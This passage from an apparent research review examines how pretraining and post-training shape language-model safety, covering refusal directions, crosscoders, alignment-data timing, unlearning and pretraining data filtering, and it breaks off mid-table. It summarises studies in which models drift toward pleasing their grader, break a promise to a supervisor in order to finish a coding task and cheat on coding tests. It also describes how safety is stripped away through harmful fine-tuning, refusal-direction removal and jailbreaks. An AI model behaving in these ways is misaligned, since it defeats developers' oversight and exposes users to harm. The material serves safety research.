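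The base models may represent harm rather than refusal, though. The direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so any model that can tell them apart might show the same pattern. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger". If so, the model still has to learn during safety training to refuse when it recognises harm, and comparing directions cannot show how large a change that requires.

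Refusal also involves more than a single direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as questions about things that do not exist. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. Differences between them became more prominent in the upper layers.

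A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. Transfer in the other direction was only 58% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

Son and colleagues also trained three of the chat models further on both kinds of refusal. In all three, the similarity between the two directions fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama's case. Late training may therefore have made small adjustments to these representations as well as reusing them.

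### How crosscoders compare two models

Arditi and colleagues could test only a direction they had already chosen. Crosscoders allow a broader search. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength f for a given token, but a separate direction in each model. If b is its direction in the base model and c its direction in the chat model, then, leaving out a constant,

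base activity ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

chat activity ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

A feature that matters only to the chat model should have a base direction of zero length. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

score = ½ × (1 + (length of c − length of b) ÷ the greater length).

A score of 0.5 indicates a shared feature, 1 a chat-only feature and 0 a base-only feature.

Minder and colleagues showed that many of the features that seemed chat-only in early crosscoders were artefacts of a training penalty. The penalty for each feature is its strength multiplied by the combined length of its directions in the base and chat models. This keeps the number of active features small, but it can also shrink a feature's direction in one model to zero when the feature contributes little to that model.

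Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The feature contributes 2.0 to the chat model's activity and 0.3 to the base model's. For each model, the crosscoder's loss is lowest when

length = contribution − ½ × penalty weight,

or zero if that would be negative. The chat direction gets a length of 1.5 and the base direction a length of zero. The score is then 1, and the feature looks chat-only even though the base model has it too.

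The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text. The total penalty for the two features is exactly the same as for one shared feature, so it does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this with identical directions.

To detect such cases, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activity. The original method had identified 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B, but most of them were not chat-only by this measure.

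They then trained a crosscoder without the length penalty, keeping only the most active features in each batch, about 100 per token on average. Small contributions no longer shrink to zero, and splitting a concept wastes one of the limited feature slots. Most of its chat-only features were genuine by the same test.

These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the highest-scoring features to the base model's activations, then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the scores did not identify which features affected behaviour.

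### What was new in the chat model

Several of the genuine chat-only features concern safety or honesty. Some respond to different kinds of harmful requests, and one responds when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences. It responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?"

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's activity at these markers alone into the base model, this changed its predictions at least as much as the most chat-specific half of the features did. Little in a base model's training would lead it to process these markers in a special way. Post-training may therefore partly add a tendency to assess the request just before answering,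 using concepts the model already had.

Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different places. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues. A base model may recognise harmful text, while the chat model also evaluates whether it should answer.

The crosscoder also missed part of the chat model's activity, and across whole answers that part accounted for at least as much of the difference in predictions as the features did. Finding few new features with a crosscoder is therefore only weak evidence that training added few.

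### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The amount of new representation also depends on the kind of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics problems. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning to imitate a teacher's full solutions, and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

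After either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the model shared most of its features with the base model. Supervised fine-tuning added many more features that seemed specific to the trained model than reinforcement learning did, most of them early on, and weakened or dropped some of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the base model's features and changed how strongly the model used them. The features most specific to this model changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training.

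Supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B more new features than reinforcement learning did, but the model then did worse on a test of common-sense questions. It scored 77.6% before either, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics.

Shi and colleagues used the same kind of length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the apparently new features may be artefacts. They used one method for both kinds of training, which makes the contrast between them more reliable than the counts. The contrast could still be biased if supervised fine-tuning strengthened shared features more than the other kind of training did, because the penalty could then make more of those features look new.

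The researchers also identified small groups of features that seemed to help the reinforcement-learning models on other subjects. Disabling these features made the models fail on questions they had answered correctly, and amplifying them helped the base models answer questions they had got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had selected questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's.

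The experiment was about mathematics, and safety training might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat post-training as a single process, or to assume that training has broader effects when it creates more new features.

### What easy reversal shows

Qi and colleagues also tested how quickly fine-tuning can undo safety training. After six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens of each answer had the highest loss and the largest gradients, so fine-tuning most changed the model's predictions for the tokens that mattered most to its safety.

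They then penalised changes to the predictions for the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes. After a full run of harmful fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. When the model was fine-tuned on harmless summarisation data, the penalty reduced the share from 23.4% to 3.2%, with little loss in summary quality. Like the self-distillation method that Kaplan and colleagues used for facts, this method protects the model's predictions rather than its weights. It only helps if the developer controls the fine-tuning.

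The model that had learned to recover from harmful openings retained more of its safety during harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove it. Weak safety training in the first few tokens therefore can't be the only reason safety is lost. Elasticity is another possible cause.

Jain and colleagues took the quick return of an old ability as evidence that fine-tuning had never removed it. Alignment also returned quickly in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that harmful fine-tuning had not removed it. Brief fine-tuning therefore seems to leave earlier learning in place, whether that learning was good or bad.

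### Is it a weakness to reuse an early representation?

Reusing existing representations is a problem if the developer wants to remove an ability. A model that still represents how to do something dangerous, and has only learned not to say it, may start saying it again after further training. The story-writing experiment shows this on a small scale. But most safety training aims to change what a model does with its knowledge, and a model needs a good representation of harm to refuse harmful requests and of truth to be honest.

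An existing representation may also generalise better than one learned from a few thousand safety examples, because the model formed it from a far wider range of text. Kumar and colleagues' results fit this idea. Compared with standard tuning, their curriculum reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% for kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for better-covered kinds. A shared representation of harm could explain why the training helped so much with requests it had hardly covered, although the models' earlier safety training may have contributed. The idea that post-training selects a character also relies on the reuse of existing representations to explain how narrow training can have broad effects.

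A model can keep refining representations that it formed early in pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared checkpoints from pretraining. OLMo-1B's accuracy on grammar tests had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion. In another model, Pythia-1B, a feature for the word ending "-ists" mattered for grammar early on but much less later, when features for broader categories such as prepositions had become important. Safety training can therefore reuse a concept that the model formed early and has refined ever since.

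Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depended so heavily on one direction that removing it disabled refusals, while most models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. This weakness has more to do with refusal's dependence on a single direction than with whether that direction came from the base model. A newly learned representation would be just as vulnerable if refusal depended on it alone. To test whether reuse itself makes safety training less durable, researchers could compare two models that refuse equally often, one relying mainly on features from its base model and the other on new ones, and measure how much further training it takes to stop each one from refusing.

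## Does the timing of alignment data decide whether its effects last?

Safety training after pretraining is often easy to undo, so several research groups have tried adding alignment data earlier. If models become rigid during pretraining, early data should shape them more deeply than the same data added late. But moving data earlier usually changes other things too. The model may see more of it, learn from it at a different learning rate, and train on more unrelated text before anyone tests the model. None of the main experiments has held all of these fixed.

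### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on this text unchanged. For another, they used a keyword list to remove most documents about AI. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in a high-stakes situation for one model and misbehaving for the other.

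They based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of their test questions. They wrote no matching documents for another 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety, to test whether the effects would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one of two actions. The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after all the models had received the same post-training and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

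| Training data | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them still chose misaligned actions 25 points less often than the ordinary model. The documents' content mattered as well as their tone. When Tice and colleagues instead used classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the results were much worse, perhaps because most of the text was about other things.

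Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

Each row reports a single training run, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. The test is simple, since the model only picks between two written options and never has to act. The released Olmo 3 model of about the same size, which had no such documents added, chose the misaligned action 13% of the time with the same prompt. It had far more pretraining and fuller post-training, so developers may be able to reach similar scores without adding these documents.

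To test whether the effects would last, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models mostly kept their scores and showed no sign of returning to their pretraining behaviour, as Ji and colleagues predict they would. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data consistently protected against this.

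### Adding the same kind of document later

Tice and colleagues also trained some models with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others with them only in a short extra stage at the end. That stage had 1 billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining text. The table shows how often models made misaligned choices on questions with matching documents. The post-trained models had no prompt about being helpful or harmless.

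| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, end only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
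| Misbehaving AI, end only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, later documents had larger effects in both directions, even though there were far fewer of them. If the models had become rigid, later documents should have had smaller effects. The learning rate helps explain the result. It had fallen to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining, but both later stages raised it to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, three-quarters of its original peak. The models therefore took large training steps on the late documents and trained on little other text afterwards.

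Post-training removed much of this advantage. Misalignment rose by 14 points in the model that saw good documents only at the end, but by 4 points in the model that saw them throughout. Earlier exposure could explain the smaller rise, but volume could explain it just as well, because the model that saw good documents throughout also read 11 times as many synthetic tokens, including some in midtraining.

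Adding the documents throughout training gave a final figure of 13.2%, and adding them only at the end gave 15.2%. This difference is too small to interpret from single runs. The order also reversed in the models whose training data had no other text about AI, where adding the documents throughout gave 15.6% and adding them only at the end gave 11.9%. With the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, adding them only at the end again gave the higher figure.

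The comparison between midtraining and the final stage is cleaner, because both used the same number of synthetic tokens and the same range of learning rates. Synthetic documents worked better when added in the final stage, both before and after post-training. However, they made up half of the text in that stage and only 1% in midtraining, so the benefit could have come from their higher concentration rather than their later timing.

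The timing of documents about misbehaving AI seemed to affect whether they helped or harmed alignment. After post-training, a model trained on them throughout was less misaligned than one trained on none, while models trained on them only late were more misaligned. In the run that produced the surprising improvement, misalignment also fell sharply at the start of midtraining, which is unexplained because the share of these documents stayed the same. Repeating that run would be the obvious way to test whether early exposure helps.

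### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

OpenAI tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on roughly 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI, and another trained on the same amount about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

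On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the copies ranked in the expected order, and training on the documents about well-behaved AI gave the best score. But the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The gaps mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents. The two copies trained on documents about AI scored about the same in five of seven chat tests. The copy trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on bad documents did better on questions about long-term human well-being. The average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly in agentic tests, which included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that could only be passed by cheating.

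Both copies trained on documents about AI did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| Feature | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
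| Synthetic text | 0.5 or 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | 340 million tokens, with no other text |
| Position | Throughout, in midtraining or at the end | After pretraining only |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and preference tuning, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice, chat and agentic tests, with reasoning first |

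The results agree in direction on the one test they share, so the main disagreement is about how far the effect spreads. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. This isolates the documents' effect but makes the experiment less like a real product. The persona selection model implies that documents make a good character available and post-training has to select it. If so, OpenAI's post-training included little that would favour that character.

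Reinforcement learning also improved scores on every chat test except blackmail, so the documents had less room to raise them. By contrast, Anthropic found that the effects of its constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether early data would have worked better, because the researchers added every document after pretraining. They list earlier insertion as a question for future work, along with the possibility that 340 million tokens were too few.

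### Starting safety data at different points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. A fourth model trained only on safe text. The safety data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, the researchers also inserted a warning marker into harmful text.

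The best starting point depended on how the models generated answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting after 20% was best. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning, which suggests a model needs to learn something about harm to avoid it.

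Sam and colleagues also tried SafeBeam, in which the model develops ten possible continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the warning marker. In most tests with it, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because those models had the most practice predicting the marker. But the models that started later resisted better when attackers used an optimised string of characters to make them comply.

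Safety data continued to the end of pretraining in every case, so an earlier start also meant more of it. The model that started at the beginning trained with it for two and a half times as long as the model that started after 60% of pretraining. If either the amount of safety data or declining plasticity were decisive, starting at the beginning should have worked best in every test, but it did not. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may use safety data better once it has learned the basics of language.

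All three models received safety data until the end of pretraining, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects of early data last after a developer stops adding safety data. Starting earlier did make it easier to distinguish safe text from harmful text using the model's internal activity. But the models with the clearest separation were not always the safest, so representing harm well evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests.

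### The same comments, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of timing. A language model wrote first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document's content against a written constitution. The comments were typically 53 tokens long and followed a special marker that stood for the assistant.

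One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only in the final stage, when the learning rate falls. The researchers excluded some repeated text from the loss so that both models learned from the same set of tokens. They then gave both models the same post-training.

In their larger experiment, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the early model followed the constitution better and chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike the training data. When the researchers ranked the values behind each model's choices, truthfulness and justice came first for the early model. The late model favoured learning and creativity, as did a model that had never seen the comments.

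The late model, however, was at least as hard to jailbreak as the early one, and both were harder to jailbreak than models trained without the comments. A developer who tested only refusals would conclude that timing made no difference.

The early model's better values also lasted fairly well. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, scores for values fell in every model, but the early model kept its lead. All the models became less resistant to harmful requests, with the success rate of attacks rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored their resistance.

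*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related benefit in models with 135 million parameters. In all four training pipelines, mixing post-training data into pretraining helped the models retain what they learned from it after later fine-tuning. Repetition may explain part of this, because the models were trained on the same kind of data again in post-training.

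### What the early advantage depends on

Most of the advantage on moral dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues post-trained the model on the original answers from public datasets instead of answers written in the style of the comments. Early data had given the model a set of values, but post-training still had to connect them to the assistant. This may be another reason for OpenAI's weak results, since its post-training made no such connection.

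Early learning can fill gaps in post-training once that connection exists. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article 21% as often as it did when trained on the full data, while the ordinary model never cited it.

The early comments affected choices on moral dilemmas more in the larger experiment than in a smaller one, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, while the late comments did little at either size. From the smaller experiment to the larger, the early model's lead over the ordinary model grew from about 2 points to 18. Its lead over the late model, only about 4 points in the smaller experiment, grew in almost the same way. This growing gap between the early and late models doesn't show that rigidity increases with more pretraining, because a loss of plasticity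 would have made the late comments less effective.

These models also had too little pretraining to be a test of rigidity. The formula from Hernandez-Garcia et al. implies that a model with 3 billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 4.5 trillion tokens, nine times as many as the largest of these models was trained on. Tice et al. and Sam et al. also trained their models on far fewer tokens than the formula's threshold for their size.

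The learning rate is a more likely cause, because it was falling when the late comments were introduced. Another possible cause is that the early model learned from each document and its comment together, while the late model trained on the documents earlier in pretraining and learned only from the comments in the final stage.

In a further test in the smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues spread the comments throughout pretraining but stopped the model from learning from the harmful documents themselves. Its score for following the constitution fell close to the ordinary model's. Learning about a harmful act and the judgement of it at the same time may therefore matter more than learning the judgement early.

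### Late examples that contradict earlier documents

Even when training on documents has changed a model's behaviour, a small amount of later data can reverse the change. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about assistants that follow the charter.

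The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. A model trained on documents about profit made the profitable choice 92% of the time, which fell to 46% when the contradictory examples favoured the charter.

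This is less surprising if training examples act as evidence about a character, because only the 164 contradictory examples distinguish the two motives. Suppose the documents have made the rule-following character nine times as likely as the profit-seeking one. If the profit-seeker is twice as likely to produce each contradictory example, then

odds after four examples = 9 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.56,

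and the profit-seeking character is already more likely.

More midtraining did not solve the problem. When Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across three models, the mix of fine-tuning examples usually mattered more. The reversal was also hard to detect in conversation, because the model trained on the contradictory examples could still describe the charter and still endorsed following rules.

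Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents even though it included no examples that contradicted them. In a smaller model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the cheapest crew.

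Most of these results come from a single run per condition, in an artificial world where following the charter has no moral weight, but they are still strong evidence that a large modern model stays easy to change. For developers who want the effects of early alignment data to last, later training that favours a different motive may be a bigger threat than declining plasticity.

### Dispositions that come from reinforcement learning

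Long reinforcement learning can unintentionally give a model such a motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

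Pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want lead to the same behavior when the grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are switched. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because the model might have generalized the grader's preference to everyone else.

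In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

For their coding tests, the researchers measure such gaps in log odds, which avoids understating changes near 0% or 100%. If p is the rate when the grader rewards a behaviour and q the rate when it rewards the opposite, then

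gap = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(q ÷ (1 − q)).

With natural logarithms, the gap in broken promises is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. At four checkpoints, they used documents that set pairs of authorities against each other on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected all the pairs.

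Results were similar for models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tests. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version trained to cheat.

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The early checkpoint already responded somewhat to the grader, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing tendency. It still changed a disposition substantially very late in training, which is hard to explain if the model had become rigid. For early alignment data to have a lasting effect, that effect would have to survive this kind of training, and a test that stops after supervised fine-tuning cannot show whether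 it does.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether timing itself matters, researchers need to separate the model's age when it sees the alignment documents from the amount of training that follows. Comparing early and late documents in runs of equal length cannot do this, because

total training = training before the documents + training after them.

If the total amount of training is fixed, moving the documents earlier always adds training after them. The experiment therefore needs runs of different lengths. It also needs enough pretraining for plasticity to decline, which for a model with 3 billion parameters may mean more than 4.5 trillion tokens. The following design would meet both conditions.

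| Run | Ordinary text before | Alignment documents | Ordinary text after | Learning rate for the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, short gap | 1 trillion tokens | 1 billion | 0.5 trillion | Standard |
| Late, short gap | 6 trillion | 1 billion | 0.5 trillion | Standard |
| Early, long gap | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 5.5 trillion | Standard |
| Late, more documents | 6 trillion | 10 billion | 0.5 trillion | Standard |
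| Late, small steps | 6 trillion | 1 billion | 0.5 trillion | One-tenth of standard |

The researchers would keep the learning rate constant, except for the change in the last run, and end every run by lowering it to zero in the same way. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) makes the general point in its title. The researchers would also mix the documents with ordinary text in the same proportion each time, because concentration may have increased the late documents' effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

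Each document should appear only once. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* models how repeated data widens the gap between performance on training text and on new text, so repetition could make a large dose look less useful than it is. Each run also needs a matching control trained on neutral documents about AI, because OpenAI's results suggest that any discussion of AI may improve scores.

Suppose the documents reduce misaligned choices by 30 points in the early run with a short gap, by 10 points in the late run with a short gap, and by 25 points in the early run with a long gap. The model's greater age would then reduce the documents' effect by 20 points, and the later training would reduce it by 5. A standard comparison of the two runs with 6.5 trillion tokens would show only a 15-point advantage for early data.

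If the reductions were instead 30, 30 and 10 points, the model would have learned equally well at both ages, and the later training would have undone 20 points of the reduction. The standard comparison would still show a 20-point advantage for late data.

The other two late runs would show how much the number of documents and the learning rate contribute to a weak late effect.

Two copies of each model should then go through the same post-training, one with safety examples that match the documents and one with no safety examples. After that, both copies should go through long reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks that sometimes reward cheating. Testing after each stage would show whether and when an early advantage disappears. The tests should include tasks in which the model takes actions, written by people who have not seen the alignment documents.

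Many of the runs could branch from shared checkpoints, so the whole design, with controls, would take about 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, roughly 16 times the computation of one of Tice and colleagues' models. At their reported $35,000 per model, one repetition would cost about $550,000, excluding the extra reinforcement learning. Researchers would need several repetitions to rule out chance.

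## Is it safer to leave knowledge out early than to suppress it late?

If late training mostly hides what a model learned in pretraining, as the wrapper experiments suggest, a little further training should bring that knowledge back. A model that never learned it would have to learn it from scratch. Developers can therefore try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

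Experiments mostly support the view that leaving scientific knowledge out early is safer than suppressing it late, although models trained on filtered data can still acquire the missing knowledge with fairly little training. The evidence is much weaker for dispositions.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Unlearning is late training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested whether it removes the knowledge or only hides it, using three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger then retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For facts from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so the model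 must still have stored most of those facts.

In a control test, a model that had never seen the facts (invented birth years) scored at most 31% after the same kind of retraining. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

When a model had learned the birth years through fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods worked much better, and accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%. Facts learned late may therefore be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, which fits the view that late training is shallow. But Deeb and Roger tested only this one set of facts learned late.

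Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared hidden and missing knowledge more directly. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network that had been trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern with arithmetic.

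A general loss of plasticity cannot explain this result. The bilingual model had trained on more text than the English-only one, so such a loss should have made it learn more slowly.

The experiment also suggests a remedy for models that have already learned something dangerous. A developer can apply unlearning and then train a new network to copy the resulting model, and much of the hidden knowledge doesn't carry over. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that uses less computation and starts from partly scrambled old weights instead of random ones. At its strongest setting, on language and arithmetic tasks, this version was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining did.

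### Filtering biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A looser version kept the flagged midtraining documents that a second-stage classifier classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

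The researchers measured the effect with a public set of questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text and tries to preserve it on other text.

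| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, no tampering | Slightly better when rating answers separately | Slightly better on multiple choice |
| Further training on related biology | Resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Less resistant by a factor of more than ten |
| Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text | No change | Protection quickly lost |
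| Answer supplied in the prompt | Used it | Mostly failed to use it |

The Wikipedia test is the best evidence on whether the knowledge was missing or hidden. General encyclopedia text teaches a model very little about specialised biology, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must have been in the model all along. Doshi and Stickland had already found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) that training on unrelated data almost completely reversed two other unlearning methods.

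Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods together generally gave the best protection. But no defence held when the researchers combined further training with relevant text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the filtered subjects during midtraining, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone. Slocum and colleagues taught a model false facts with synthetic documents, but they taught one consistent fact at a time. O'Brien and colleagues instead rewrote thousands of papers separately, and they suspect that the rewritten papers did not form a coherent set of beliefs.

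Even 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what these models trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge it is not much in absolute terms. They think a lack of good data, rather than of computing power, may be the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge.

### When filtering leaves knowledge behind

The advantage of early filtering over late unlearning can be much smaller than tenfold. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much further training each model needed before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest models.

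| Method | Training needed, relative to late unlearning |
|---|---|
| Late unlearning | 1 |
| Removing medical documents | 1.5 |
| Keeping medical tokens as context, but not learning to predict them | 3 |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 |

Removing documents probably did so little because it left a lot of medicine in the data. The document filter classed 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% contained at least one medical token. A model can learn medicine from a sentence about an infection in an article about farming. The models in the second row therefore still had a good deal of medical knowledge, though less than usual.

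The difference between the filters was even larger before any further training. Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model could match the medical predictions of the document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth of the computation, and those of the model trained without medical tokens with less than one seven-thousandth.

### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can also suppress knowledge while pretraining is still under way. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, first removed the most medical documents from their data, up to 20% of all tokens. They then used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction,

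new weight = old weight + learning rate × gradient,

which makes it worse at predicting the medical text. Ordinary training between these steps repaired much of the damage to other subjects.

The table covers models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show each model's increase in loss over an unfiltered model, and the last column shows how many tokens of medical text it needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text. Late unlearning was used in addition to filtering.

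| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed |
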